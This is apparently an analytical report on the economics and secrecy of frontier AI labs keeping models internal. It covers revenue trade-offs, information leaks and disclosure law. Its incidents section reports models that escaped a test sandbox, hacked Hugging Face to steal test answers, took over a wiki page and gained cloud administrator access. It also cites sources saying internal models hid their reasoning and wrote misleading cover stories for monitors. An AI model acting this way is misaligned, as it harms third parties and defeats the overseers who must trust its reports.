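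These figures measure how much OpenAI's researchers use agents, not how much they gain from them. As Liberty points out, 3.1 agent-workdays do not make research 3.1 times as fast, because other parts of the work become the bottleneck. If OpenAI had 2,000 researchers (an assumption) and each used $600 of computing per working day, they would use roughly $78 million of it in a 65-day quarter. Losing 10% of its second-quarter revenue would have cost OpenAI $670 million, nearly nine times as much.

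Agents may well be worth nine times their price. The AI researcher who guessed that $100,000 of computing might replace $1,000,000 of salaries assumed a ratio of ten, and the average researcher probably uses more than the median one. But OpenAI can get most of the value of using the model while selling it to everyone else, and V includes only the added value of having the model exclusively.

Thibault Sottiaux, who leads OpenAI's coding agent Codex, wrote in September that GPT-6 Astra was "probably our biggest competitive advantage while it wasn't generally available." He said productivity had jumped so much that his team would release some of its planned work at the company's autumn conference instead of in mid-2027. He was promoting a model that had just gone on sale, so he may have overstated the benefit.

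The value of a six-month lead can be estimated from Anthropic's revenue, which rose from $4.7 billion in the first quarter of 2026 to $17.0 billion in the third. A company that had done everything six months earlier would have earned about $12 billion more in the first quarter, more than twice the $5.1 billion that Anthropic would lose in the 30% case. Similarly, a one-month lead is worth about $2 billion a quarter, which is more than a 10% loss of revenue but less than a 20% loss. These estimates favor withholding the model, because they assume that customers would have been ready to buy earlier and that one private model could move the whole business ahead by the full length of the lead.

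Liberty thinks the crucial question is whether a company can extend its private lead faster than rivals catch up. If Larkfield uses Heron to finish a successor before rivals match Heron, it can release Heron and still be a generation ahead. OpenAI seems to have been in this position in September, when it announced a mathematical proof by an unreleased model "significantly more capable than GPT-6 Astra" within days of releasing Astra.

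The value of internal use is probably about to rise. Anthropic warned in its filing that it "may imminently meet" its own definition of progress dramatically accelerated by AI, based on internal estimates and its expectations for future models. Mowshowitz reads the same filing as a plan to win by having models build their successors, so Anthropic's management presumably values internal use highly.

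A company may also get much of V without withholding the model. It could sell Heron with filters that refuse to help with advanced AI research, so that rivals could use it to write ordinary software but not to build a comparable model. The company would lose few sales, since most customers don't train frontier models. Anthropic already uses similar filters for hacking and biology on Fable 5. Filters are imperfect, though, and rivals could still distill Heron's other abilities.

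### Who else might pay

Larkfield can most easily afford to withhold Heron by selling smaller models distilled from it, because this reduces s directly. This works less well when rivals sell their largest models, since a small model can rarely do everything that the model it was distilled from can.

A rich parent company can cover the revenue lost by keeping a model private. Alphabet, which owns Google, had revenue of more than $400 billion in 2025, mostly from advertising, so it could pay for Gemini even if nobody bought access to it. Google has nevertheless sold its best models quickly. It gave Gemini 4 Argon to selected partners on 30 September 2026, then released it to the public on 13 October. Google may have used the model internally for much longer, but it seems that the company most able to afford secrecy still wants its users to have a good model, if only because they might otherwise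 switch to ChatGPT.

Google also profits from a competitor's sales. Anthropic has agreed to spend about $121 billion on Google's cloud, and Google bought some of the private shares in November. Amazon also benefits, since it sells Claude to its own cloud customers, and Fortune (2026) valued Amazon's stake in Anthropic at about $74 billion based on an April filing. These partners would lose some sales if Anthropic withheld its best model, but Anthropic would still owe them for computing. The chipmakers that bought shares, such as Nvidia and AMD, have even less reason to object, because they sell the same chips whether Anthropic uses them for customers or for research.

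Investors have also funded a laboratory with no product at all. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, co-founded Safe Superintelligence in June 2024, saying it would sell nothing until it had built a safe superintelligence. By late 2025 it had raised about $3 billion, and investors had valued it at $32 billion. So some investors will fund research that earns no revenue, at least when the founder is very famous. But $3 billion would cover less than two months of Anthropic's spending on short-term computing alone. Safe Superintelligence is therefore only weak evidence that a frontier company can survive without sales, though it is good evidence that a small laboratory can. Sutskever told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in November 2025 that he had come to see more value in releasing AI gradually.

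A government could be the sole customer, as the US government was for the most secret military technologies. Replacing all of Anthropic's sales at the third-quarter pace would cost about $68 billion a year, roughly 7% of American defence spending. Washington could afford that, but it has never spent nearly that much on AI models. In July 2025 the Pentagon signed contracts with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI worth up to $200 million each, a little more than Anthropic now sells in a day. The government would probably also want a say in what the company did with the model, which might remove the reason for keeping it private.

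Larkfield could instead use Heron to make money directly. Trading would suit a secretive company, since a trader can disclose its profits without revealing how it made them. But the profits may be too small. Jane Street, one of the most successful trading firms in the world, earned about $20.5 billion from trading in 2024, almost exactly what Anthropic would lose in a year in the 30% case. A much better trader's opportunities would also shrink, because its own trades move prices. Drugs have a larger market. Merck's cancer drug Keytruda, the world's best-selling drug, brought in about $29 billion in 2024. But it took ten years from approval to reach that figure, and a new drug must first go through years of clinical trials. Drugs could repay investors in the 2030s, but Anthropic would have to pay its bills sooner.

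### How soon would customers have something better?

Customers who want the best model could leave at once, because the leading companies are closely matched. Epoch AI, a research group, combines many tests into a single index of capability. In October, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra led the index with 169, while Gemini 4 Argon and Claude Fable 5.1 both scored 166. If Anthropic had kept Opus 5.5 to itself, its best public model would have been level with Google's and three points behind OpenAI's. Many customers might not have noticed such a small gap, but withholding a second model would have hurt Anthropic more.

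Open-weight models trail closed ones by some months. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan et al., 2026) divides the history of language models into three eras, runs the main tests of each era on its models, and measures how long open-weight models took to match the first leading closed model. It finds that this time has roughly halved in each era. In the reasoning era, which began in late 2024, it was about eight and a half months. In the current era of agents, Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 passed Claude Opus 4.5 in 4.8 months, and Z.ai's GLM-5.2 passed OpenAI's GPT-5.2 in six.

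The real gap is probably wider than this. Developers can train a model on tasks that closely resemble a public test, which raises its score more than its usefulness. Kimi K3 scores higher than Fable 5 on the same combined measure, yet Cloutier and colleagues prefer Fable for their own work. Epoch estimates that the best open-weight model is six to seven months behind in hacking ability, though some of the scores it used are based on only a few tests.

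Suppose Larkfield goes six months without a release. By then, an open-weight model may be about as good as its best product. Anthropic and OpenAI between them have released a new model every 51 days on average, so Larkfield's customers will have seen three or four newer models in that time. Larkfield would also have to cut its prices. David Roodman and Luke Emberson found that the cost of a fixed level of AI performance fell by about 47% per quarter over three years (summarised in Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). At that rate, an old model that earned $100 million in one quarter would earn $53 million in the next and $28 million in the one after that, if customers used it just as much and Larkfield matched the market's price.

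Customers usually buy more as prices fall, so the drop would be smaller in practice. Anthropic's revenue rose by $5.4 billion between the second and third quarters even though price cuts and discounts reduced it by about $600 million. Still, the assumed loss of 30% looks too low for a company that withheld every new model for a year while its competitors kept releasing theirs.

Withholding would in turn slow the followers down a little. Cloutier and colleagues think that rivals catch up partly by working out what a leading company did and partly by distillation. Outsiders can't distill a model they can't use. But this helps Larkfield only if the other leading companies also withhold their models. If OpenAI sells an equally good one, rivals can learn from that instead.

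### Can customers leave?

Anthropic's customers can leave more easily than Anthropic can stop paying its suppliers. About 80% of its revenue comes from customers who pay for what they use, and many of them can cut their usage or end the contract with little or no notice. At the end of June, customers had signed contracts for about $10.8 billion of revenue that Anthropic had not yet recorded, slightly less than its revenue for that quarter.

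PitchBook's investment research note *Anthropic* (2026) is more optimistic about customer loyalty. It estimates that a benchmark lead loses half its value in six to twelve months, but that switching costs last longer because companies have built Claude Code into their testing and compliance systems. This seems right for large firms over a quarter or two, but they could move over a year. Anthropic's revenue depends heavily on these firms, with about 250 customers each paying it more than $10 million a year.

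Anthropic's third quarter gives some idea of what happens when a company falls behind. Revenue growth slowed from 144% in the second quarter to 47% in the third. Mowshowitz attributes this mostly to the relative quality of the models, since customers disliked several versions of Opus while GPT-6 Astra was impressive. He also mentions Fable's rules on data retention and a possible summer lull, so the effect of quality is hard to isolate. Revenue still rose, but a quarter with slightly worse models slows the growth Anthropic needs to pay its later bills.

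Customers seem willing to pay a lot for the best model. Stewart reports that six leading Chinese AI companies, several of which give their models away, together earn about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined. Lower prices and distrust of Chinese suppliers explain some of this gap. But if a cheap model a few months behind were good enough for most buyers, the gap should be much smaller.

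Anthropic is trying to move large customers into multi-year contracts that offer lower prices in return for minimum payments. It wants to match its income to its computing bills, but such contracts would also reduce the revenue a company loses by keeping a model secret. If Larkfield keeps Heron to itself, a customer that has committed to pay for three years can't leave in response, though it may refuse to renew.

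### What can shareholders do?

Ordinary shareholders cannot force Anthropic to release a model. According to the cover of Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the founders jointly hold a special share with 50.1% of the votes on most matters. A separate trust, whose members have no financial stake, generally elects a majority of the board. Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against its public purpose and the interests of people its conduct affects. This makes it easier for the board to defend a decision that costs money, such as withholding a dangerous model.

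Shareholders can sell, however, and the price they paid assumes a lot of growth. At $83 a share, investors valued Anthropic at about $1.5 trillion (Oreskovic, 2026, *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 per share*), or 22 times its annual sales at the third-quarter pace. If investors came to expect slower growth, the share price would fall. Some staff might then leave for a rival, because Anthropic pays them partly in shares. Anthropic would also have to sell a larger stake in itself to raise the next $100 billion. Withholding therefore reduces K as well as R, and the reduction in K is probably more serious for a company with bills until 2045.

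But investors may also reward secrecy if they believe in V. Someone who thinks the winner of the race to superintelligence will take most of the profits should prefer a company that uses its chips for research. Before its share sale, Anthropic disclosed that it planned to use its models to build new ones and might withhold some, and investors bought the shares above the expected price range.

### Patel's argument about incentives

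Patel (2026), in *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, wants a law requiring companies to release any model they use to build its successor. Without one, he expects them to stop releasing their best models. He worries about the internal-external gap, the difference in months or capability between the best model a company uses itself and the best one it offers to the public. He thinks the downsides of releasing a model will grow sharply for the leading company while the benefits shrink.

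He gives several reasons why releasing models will become more burdensome. To release a model, a company has to build filters and interfaces, arrange secure access through cloud partners, and deal with lawyers and the press. It also has to train the model for tasks that its own researchers hardly need, such as designing slides. This work is tedious and delays the next model. Releases may also become unpopular, especially if each one threatens another group of office workers, and the government might respond harshly. A company could avoid the blame by keeping its models private.

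Patel argues that the benefits fall because a company will earn far more in the long run by reaching superintelligence first than by getting slightly more use out of today's models. As progress speeds up, a gap of the same number of months will also mean a larger difference in capability.

The events of 2026 support him on the burdens of releasing a model. The June restrictions applied to models that Anthropic had released, and its American staff could still use them, so a company that had never released them would have avoided the restrictions. Release also takes time. Cloutier and colleagues estimate that Fable 5 went on sale 114 days after its underlying model finished training, if training ended in mid-February. A company with $17 billion in quarterly revenue can easily pay for this work, but the delay matters because the experts and chips that prepare a release could be working on the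 next model.

The accounts give less support to the claim that benefits are falling. Anthropic's quarterly revenue rose about twelvefold in a year, and the company credits new models and products that expanded usage. In dollars, the benefit of releasing a model has never been higher. A bigger gap in capability makes the private model more useful in the laboratory, but customers would also pay more for it. Patel's argument therefore needs V to grow faster than revenue. That's possible if models begin to build much better successors, but nobody has shown it with figures yet.

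Patel's argument also depends on how soon superintelligence arrives. A company in Anthropic's position that expects to reach it by the end of 2028 would owe about $273 billion by then, assuming its commitments fall evenly between now and 2030. With flat sales and a 30% loss of revenue, it would have about $371 billion, nearly $100 billion more than it needs. Its capital alone would almost cover the bills. If superintelligence takes until 2035, the company needs many years of growing revenue, and withholding its best models looks reckless. Two companies with identical accounts could therefore make opposite decisions because they disagree about timelines.

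Competition is the other weak point in Patel's prediction. He describes the incentives of the leading company, but on Epoch's index, five models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google were within three points of one another in October. A company with a narrow lead gains little by keeping its best model private, because its rivals' models are nearly as good, and it quickly loses customers. The prediction fits a company that is well ahead. Outsiders can't be sure whether one already is, because the index doesn't include unreleased models. If all the leading companies have private models of similar strength, the gap between private and public models could widen without any one company deciding to widen it.

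Anthropic could afford to continue its November pause on releases for several quarters. If rivals keep releasing new models in the meantime, outsiders should get their first real measurement of s from Anthropic's published accounts for the first half of 2027.

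## What do outsiders know about unreleased AI models, and how do they find out?

Epoch's index covers only released models, so anyone who wants to know which company is ahead has to learn about unreleased models some other way. They want to know the internal-external gap, which is the time since a company first had a model better than the best one it sells. The gap grows by a day every day until the company releases that model, then falls to the age of any better model it has built in the meantime.

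### How many months

In the April 2025 essay *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*, Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who leads the forecasting group AI Futures Project, guessed that the public typically learns of a frontier capability three to nine months after it first exists. He gave no data for this estimate.

Two older OpenAI models roughly fit the guess. In *How useful is the information you get*, a spring 2026 post on the blog of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, Buck writes that GPT-4's main training ended about seven months before its release. He also writes that o1, OpenAI's first model trained to reason at length before answering, was kept secret for ten months.

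Buck thinks the gap has since shrunk because competition pushes companies to release quickly. He estimates that access to all the private information an employee can see would be worth about as much to him as seeing public information from 2.5 months in the future. The median employee he asked gave a similar answer. His estimate measures something different from Kokotajlo's, since an employee knows about one company's models but must wait for news of the others. Buck also hears a lot of gossip, so most people would learn more from a job at an AI company than he would.

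### From first use to general sale

Claude Mythos Preview has the best-documented timeline. Anthropic saw signs early in training that the model would be unusually capable. Before letting staff use it widely, the company spent 24 hours checking whether the model might damage its internal systems, which it had not done for any earlier model. According to Anthropic, staff began using the model on 24 February 2026.

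An accidental leak revealed the model's existence on 26 March. On 7 April Anthropic announced it, published its test results and opened it to selected organisations through Project Glasswing, a programme for finding and fixing flaws in important software. Anthropic (2026) named Apple, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and Google among the partners. The terms restricted them to security work, but Google could now see for itself how good a direct competitor's model was at hacking.

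About 50 organisations had access to the model at first. According to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), they had found more than 10,000 serious flaws by 2 June, when the company invited about 150 more organisations. A week later, anyone could use Fable 5, a model of the same class.

Outsiders therefore learned of Mythos 30 days after staff began using it, and learned how strong it was after 42 days. The public got a comparable model after 105 days, within Kokotajlo's range, but Anthropic kept Mythos 5, the version without Fable 5's filters, for trusted partners. AI Futures Project's *Beware delaying public deployment*, written in late June, still counted Mythos as unreleased after four months, which seems the better way to count for hacking ability.

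The start of internal use is harder to date for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a restricted first period of internal use but gives no dates. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) mentions tests of a model from the same family, which places it inside the company by July. OpenAI launched Astra on 3 September for a limited set of organisations and promised it to paying customers within days, so the gap between internal use and release was at least about two months.

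| Model | Inside the company | Existence public | Strength public | General sale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | By November 2023 | November 2023, as a rumour about "Q*" | September 2024 | September 2024 |
| Mythos Preview | 24 February 2026 | 26 March | 7 April | 9 June, as Fable 5 |
| GPT-6 Astra | By July 2026 | August | 1 September | Days after 3 September |

In all three cases, outsiders heard of the model before they knew how good it was, and the companies have kept most of the training method secret. But each company eventually wanted to sell something. A model that its maker never meant to mention would be missing from the table.

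OpenAI already had a stronger unreleased model when Astra went on sale. Five days after the launch, OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) revealed that the company had been training this successor since 28 August. Thousands of agents running on the new model were already working on the Navier–Stokes problem when the first customers got Astra.

### Why the same gap can hide more

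A gap in months says little about capability unless one also knows how fast models are improving:

gap in capability = speed of progress × gap in months

Epoch AI calculates that since January 2026 the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by four months on average, or 8 points on its index, which is similar to the gap between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. If companies improved their models twice as fast, a four-month lead would equal about 16 points. This is why Buck warns that two months of inside information could matter far more once AI models do most of the research.

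Anthropic's work on the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, shows how much can happen in a few months. If the hypothesis is true, all the interesting zeros of a certain function lie on one line. Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (10 August 2026) described how an unreleased version of Claude had raised the share of these zeros proven to lie on the line from 41.6% to 67.2%. The company did not expect the techniques to lead to a full proof. An Anthropic mathematician announced such a proof 102 days later. He may have used a different version of Claude or spent much more effort, but an outsider who relied on the August post would have badly underestimated the company's models by November.

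The size of a gap also depends on the test. The table uses some of the scores in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* to compare Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol, the best model OpenAI's customers could use before Astra.

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Adapting to unfamiliar puzzle environments (ARC-AGI-3) | 17.8% | 99.9% |
| Exploiting software flaws from June to August 2026 | 5.5% | 39.0% |
| Software engineering (DeepSWE) | 72.7% | 74.1% |
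| General index by Artificial Analysis | 60.9 | 61.2 |

By some of these measures, a programmer outside OpenAI was missing very little in August, while a security team was missing a great deal. (OpenAI changed two settings when it ran Astra on the puzzle test, so that comparison may make Astra look better than it is.) Outsiders who hear only that a company has "a much better model" can't tell whether the improvement is small or large for a particular kind of work.

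### How the information gets out

| Channel | Example | What outsiders learned |
|---|---|---|
| Staff talking to reporters | Axios, November 2026 | Existence, and strength in general terms |
| Rumours between companies | Mathematical results, September 2026 | Existence, with the strength wrong |
| Published results | Proofs on fluids and prime numbers | Existence, and strength in one field |
| Security incidents | The break-in at Hugging Face | Existence, and strength at hacking |
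| Accidental leaks | Anthropic's draft announcement | Existence and rough strength |
| Company statements | OpenAI's warning about Astra | Existence, and strength as the company measured it |
| Resignations | An OpenAI researcher's complaint | How the company behaves |
| Visible data centres | A site in Texas | Roughly how much computing exists |
| Theft | The 2023 hack of OpenAI | Part of the method, for the thief |

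Mills's sources for her 24 November report described debates inside Anthropic and OpenAI, in which some insiders wanted to keep future models for internal use only and others wanted to stop training new ones. The sources also said that the most advanced internal models sometimes hid their reasoning or wrote a misleading "cover story" for the people monitoring them. The accounts of more than two dozen sources are strong evidence that the models exist, and the spokespeople who replied did not dispute it. These accounts are weaker evidence of how good the models are, because people who talk to reporters about danger are probably more worried than their colleagues, and no source gave a figure that could be compared with a released model.

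Employees who talk to outsiders can lose their jobs. Woo and Palazzolo reported in *OpenAI Researchers, Including Ally of Sutskever, Fired for Alleged Leaking* that OpenAI fired two researchers in 2024 for alleged leaking. The risk of being fired may deter staff more from revealing a training method than from voicing a general worry about safety.

### Rumours and proofs

Staff also talk to friends at other companies. Buck often gets his best gossip about one AI company from people who work at another. In September 2026, one such rumour affected what a competitor did.

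On 1 September OpenAI heard a false rumour that someone had solved two of the Millennium Prize Problems, famous mathematical questions that each carry a million-dollar prize. It put its new internal model to work on all the open ones. About 88 hours after the first agents started, they had proved that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the motion of fluids, can break down, with the fluid's speed growing without limit in a finite time. OpenAI later traced the rumour to Levent Alpöge of Anthropic and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University, who had solved a related problem about fluids without friction.

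The rumour included no details of the method and exaggerated the result, but it was enough to make a rival, OpenAI, try. This fits the National Academies' view that knowing a technology exists may matter most. However, OpenAI already had reason to try because its new model was doing unusually well on tests, so the rumour probably brought the attempt forward by weeks at most.

Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) raises the reverse worry, that researchers who use AI companies' tools may reveal their unpublished work to those companies. OpenAI denied having seen two researchers' work before they released it, but could not rule out that anonymised data from their use of its products had helped improve its models.

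A published proof reveals much more than a rumour does. OpenAI disclosed that the successful group had about 10,000 agents running at once, and that all the groups working on Navier–Stokes together produced roughly 130 billion tokens, the word fragments that models write in. At the $50 per million output tokens that OpenAI charges for Astra, that output would cost about $6.5 million. So eleven days after training began, outsiders learned that the model existed, what it could do in mathematics and roughly what the work cost, but not how OpenAI had trained it.

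Companies publish such results to win prestige, and in this case OpenAI also said it wanted to inform the world about the pace of progress. Individual scientists have their own reasons. Alpöge announced his proof of the Riemann hypothesis on 20 November in a personal statement. Before writing a paper, he released millions of lines of code that let a computer check the proof (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Anthropic Mathematician Claims He's Solved the Riemann Hypothesis Using Claude*). He called the timing "horrible" but said "I just could not live if I waited even longer" (Deccan Chronicle, 2026, *Anthropic Researcher Claims to Solve Riemann Problem With Claude*). A company that wants to hide a model's strength would have to stop its scientists from publishing their best work.

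### Incidents and accidents

In July 2026 Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, announced that an AI agent had broken into its systems. The following week OpenAI (2026) explained that its own models had done it while being tested on a set of hacking tasks with most safeguards off. The models had found a previously unknown flaw, used it to reach the internet, and broken into Hugging Face to steal the answers to the test.

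One of the models was unreleased and "even more capable" than GPT-5.6 Sol. A week later OpenAI added that this model was a research prototype it had never meant to release. OpenAI was already discussing the model in public, since Fortune (2026) mentions another post that week about an escape by the same model. But without such escapes, outsiders might never have heard of it. It is the best evidence that companies have strong models that would not appear in any product announcement.

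The public is more likely to learn about an incident that affects computers outside the company, because the victim can report it. Fortune (2026) reported in September that a group of OpenAI's agents had taken over a page on a German wiki, an incident OpenAI had not disclosed. When agents stay inside the company's network, outsiders depend on the company to find out what happened. They know that agents gained administrator access to part of OpenAI's own cloud systems mainly because OpenAI investigated the Hugging Face incident.

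Outsiders learned about Mythos through ordinary carelessness. Anthropic's publishing software made every uploaded file public unless someone changed a setting, which left nearly 3,000 unpublished files open to anyone who looked. *Anthropic acknowledges testing new AI model representing 'step change' in capabilities* (Nolan, 2026) describes a draft announcement among them that named the model, placed it in a new class above Opus, and described it as expensive to run and "far ahead" of any other model at hacking. According to the draft, the model had "dramatically higher scores" than Opus 4.6, but Nolan quotes no numbers and nothing about training. The leak came only twelve days before Anthropic announced the model.

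Days later, Anthropic also leaked the source code of Claude Code, its programming tool (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic mistakenly leaks its own AI coding tool's source code*). This was a rare leak of method. Competitors could learn from it how Anthropic turns a model into a useful programmer, but not how to train the model.

### What companies choose to say

Outsiders learn most of what they know about an unreleased model's exact strength from its maker. On 1 September, two days before launch, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that the model had reached "Critical", the level at which it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without step-by-step guidance. *OpenAI Halts AI Training on Advanced Model* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that less than two weeks earlier, OpenAI had said it was slowing the development and release of new models over security and alignment concerns.

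Such statements are precise but selective. When Anthropic's staff began using Mythos Preview, the company's latest risk report discussed nothing more capable than Opus 4.6. For the next month, someone who read only Anthropic's official publications could not have known the company had a better model. Companies now have some legal duties to report on internal models, which the next section covers.

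In November OpenAI also let in embedded evaluators, outside assessors who work inside an AI company with nearly the access an employee has. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, and sets rules for when they may publish. These evaluators should learn far more than any reporter about how capable OpenAI's models are, but the public will learn only what those rules allow.

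People who resign from an AI company mostly reveal how it behaves. eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research* reports the accusation and OpenAI's reply that it had expanded its economic research. If the accusation is true, outsiders should trust OpenAI's publications less, but they know no more about what its unreleased models can do.

Companies cannot hide large data centres. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) mentions a site in Texas, and commercial satellite pictures are now sharp enough for an analyst to count a building's cooling units and estimate how much power its chips draw. These estimates give an upper limit on a company's computing power, but they don't show whether the chips are serving customers or training a new model. The same article also reports that other models had a significant role in supervising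 Astra's training.

Theft reverses the usual order, because the thief may get the method or the model itself while the public learns nothing. AI Frontiers describes hidden models as something America's adversaries badly want. Someone who copied Heron's weights from Larkfield could run the model and test its capabilities at leisure, and Larkfield might never find out.

### How long methods stay hidden

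No channel in the table has given the public a full training recipe for a frontier model. Methods come out, but usually because a rival finds or publishes them. Buck's example is the "Chinchilla" scaling laws, which show how to divide a fixed amount of computing power between a larger model and more training text. Staff at Anthropic and OpenAI knew them before Google's DeepMind published them. OpenAI was also secretive about using reinforcement learning to train models to write out their reasoning. Buck has heard that it wrongly assumed its competitors already knew about this.

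He doubts that today's leading companies have many such secrets, because open-weight models follow fairly closely behind even though their makers have less computing power and worse data. He concedes that distillation makes the gap in methods look smaller than it is. Outsiders also cannot easily count secrets they have not discovered. Methods stay secret longer than the existence of the models they produce, but there are too few examples to say by how much.

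### Could a few dozen people hide a decisive model?

Kokotajlo's essay is about keeping artificial general intelligence (AGI) secret, which would matter much more than keeping Mythos secret. He defines AGI as a system at least as good as the best humans at every cognitive task. He expects its makers to hide it for some months while it automates their research and builds stronger successors. They would fear public backlash, faster competition and a shutdown by the government. Only a few teams, the leadership and the security staff would know what the latest systems could do, and a few dozen people would have to judge whether those systems were safe.

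The number of people matters a great deal. Suppose everyone who knows has the same chance p of telling an outsider in any month. If n people know, the secret lasts m months with probability

(1 − p)^(n × m)

If each person who knows a secret independently has a 0.1% chance of leaking it each month, a secret known to 40 people has a 79% chance of lasting six months. For a secret known to 2,000 people, the chance is less than one in 100,000. The 0.1% figure is invented, and at 0.5% even the secret known to 40 people would have only a 30% chance. Real people also do not decide independently, since one worrying event may push several to talk at once.

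Far more than a few dozen people now know about unreleased models. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to its staff for "widespread internal use", was testing it with customers by late March and also let government organisations test it. Mills had more than two dozen sources, which would be most of the people in a circle as small as Kokotajlo's. Companies also have a good reason to let many staff use their best model. As Liberty points out, the advantage depends on how well the whole organisation uses the model, so a company that shows it to 40 people gives up much of the benefit.

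That reason weakens as models do more of the work themselves. Kokotajlo argues that AGI would let research proceed with fewer people than earlier secret projects such as Google's Maven (a Pentagon contract) and Dragonfly (a censored search engine for China). Staff objections helped bring both to public attention in 2018. The Navier–Stokes project suggests he may be right about the number of people, since 10,000 agents did the mathematics and a small team could presumably have directed them. But that team could not easily have hidden the computing the agents used from colleagues who wanted the same chips.

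Companies' safety measures may also help them keep secrets. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI encrypted its Astra models, isolated them more strictly and initially restricted who could use them. These measures reduce the risk of theft and of another escape, but also the number of people who could tell a reporter what the models can do.

A few dozen people could therefore probably hide a model's exact strength for several months, and its method for longer. Hiding its existence would be harder, because the company would have to stop publishing its results, avoid incidents on other people's systems and explain to the rest of its staff what the chips were being used for. No frontier company is known to have tried all this, though outsiders wouldn't know if one had succeeded. Kokotajlo himself notes that secrecy might be impossible if the model had to learn continuously from millions of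 customers.

Keeping a model secret even briefly could matter. OpenAI's head of Codex said that having Astra early moved some plans forward by half a year, and Astra was probably private for only a few months. If progress became several times faster, a company might gain a decisive lead in about a month, which is how long it took outsiders to learn about Mythos.

### The Manhattan Project

Kokotajlo compares a secret AGI project with the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. He says the project hid from Congress, partly because its leaders feared losing their funding, but failed to hide from the Soviet Union. According to him, Stalin knew more about it than Congress did. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos, gave Soviet intelligence a detailed description of the plutonium bomb. Officials did tell a handful of congressional leaders in 1944, because they needed more money,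 but most members learned about the bomb when the public did.

The Manhattan Project could employ more than 100,000 people at its peak and still keep its purpose from the public because most of them knew only their own task. A worker who watched dials at a uranium plant did not know what the uranium was for. An AI company would find it harder to divide up knowledge this way, since anyone who uses the model for an afternoon learns roughly how good it is.

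Larkfield also has to convince customers and investors that its models will keep improving, whereas the army sold nothing and needed only a few officials to approve its spending. Everyone can see Larkfield's current product and guess that it has a stronger model in the laboratory. In 1944, by contrast, few people outside physics suspected that an atomic bomb was possible.

But customers don't force Larkfield to reveal how much better Heron is. Larkfield can keep selling its older models, and the leading companies could probably afford to do this for several quarters. Shareholders see revenue and computing bills in the accounts, but not test scores for unreleased models. A company that needs customers will therefore find it hard to hide its whole business, but much easier to hide a sudden leap in capability.

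The analogy fits government best. Kokotajlo predicts that even a company with bad intentions would tell the White House, because a president who was already involved would treat a whistleblower as a traitor. As of 2026, part of the executive branch already knows things the public doesn't, because officials can test some frontier models before release. They have refused to publish the rules for these tests. Members of Congress may know more than their predecessors did in 1944, since they can follow AI in the press, but they could still be months behind.

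Kokotajlo also expects China's government to learn whatever the American public is told. He once feared that announcing a breakthrough would make rivals race harder, but he now thinks they will race as hard as they can regardless, so openness would do less harm. His argument is stronger for a model's existence and strength than for its weights and method, which a foreign state would still have to steal. The thief would have good reason to keep the theft secret. The American public learned that Fuchs was a spy only after he confessed in 1950, almost five years after he handed over the atomic bomb design.

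## What must companies disclose about AI models they use only internally?

Companies must disclose much less about a model they use only internally than about one they sell, and most of what they disclose about internal models stays confidential. The European Union, California and New York have passed laws that require the largest AI companies to give officials some information about unreleased models. American securities law and several voluntary promises add a little more disclosure. Outsiders have mostly learned about these models through leaks, accidents and announcements that companies chose to make.

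### Why most rules start at release

Legislators usually regulate a product when it goes on the market, because that gives them a clear date for checking it and because most of the harm comes from customers using it. Once a product is on sale, regulators can also learn about it without relying on the company's disclosures. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, point out that users complain, researchers run tests, journalists write stories and competitors look for faults. Regulators get none of this information about a model that only employees can use.

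In industries where the danger begins before a product is sold, regulators step in before the sale. The US nuclear regulator posts inspectors at power plants, and drug companies must submit their trial plans before they test a drug on people. Frontier AI arguably belongs with these industries, since a company may give an internal model fewer safeguards than a product, access to the company's code and a role in building the next model. But even people who wanted AI rules have concentrated on products. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), says his company has long advocated risk assessments for "commercially released models".

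Kwon and Casper examined the EU's AI Act and its code of practice, the California and New York laws, and a bill in Congress, and found the same three gaps in all of them. It is often unclear whether a rule covers internal use. Companies assess models at fixed moments, although an internal model may change every week. Officials can't find out for themselves which internal models exist, so they don't know what to ask for.

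The AI Risk Evaluation Act, a bill two senators introduced in September 2025, would let the Energy Department demand a developer's code, training data and model weights. A developer that refused could not deploy its model, but the bill defines "deploy" as giving someone access outside the developer's custody. A company that used the model only internally could therefore ignore the demand for years without penalty. The department would probably never make the demand anyway, because it would not know the model existed.

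Fixed assessments can miss gains that build up over many small updates. Suppose a company promises to tell its regulator whenever an update raises a model's score on a hacking test by five points or more. If it updates the model every week for twelve weeks and each update adds one point, the score rises by twelve points, but no single update is large enough to report.

Stix and colleagues were more hopeful about existing law. In 2025 they reviewed more than 20 passed and proposed legal texts from the United States and the European Union. In most of them, "deploy" could mean more than a public or commercial release, and some definitions explicitly included internal use. This helps a regulator who is willing to go to court, but it helps much less with everyday compliance because a company facing a fine will argue for the narrower meaning.

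### The European Union

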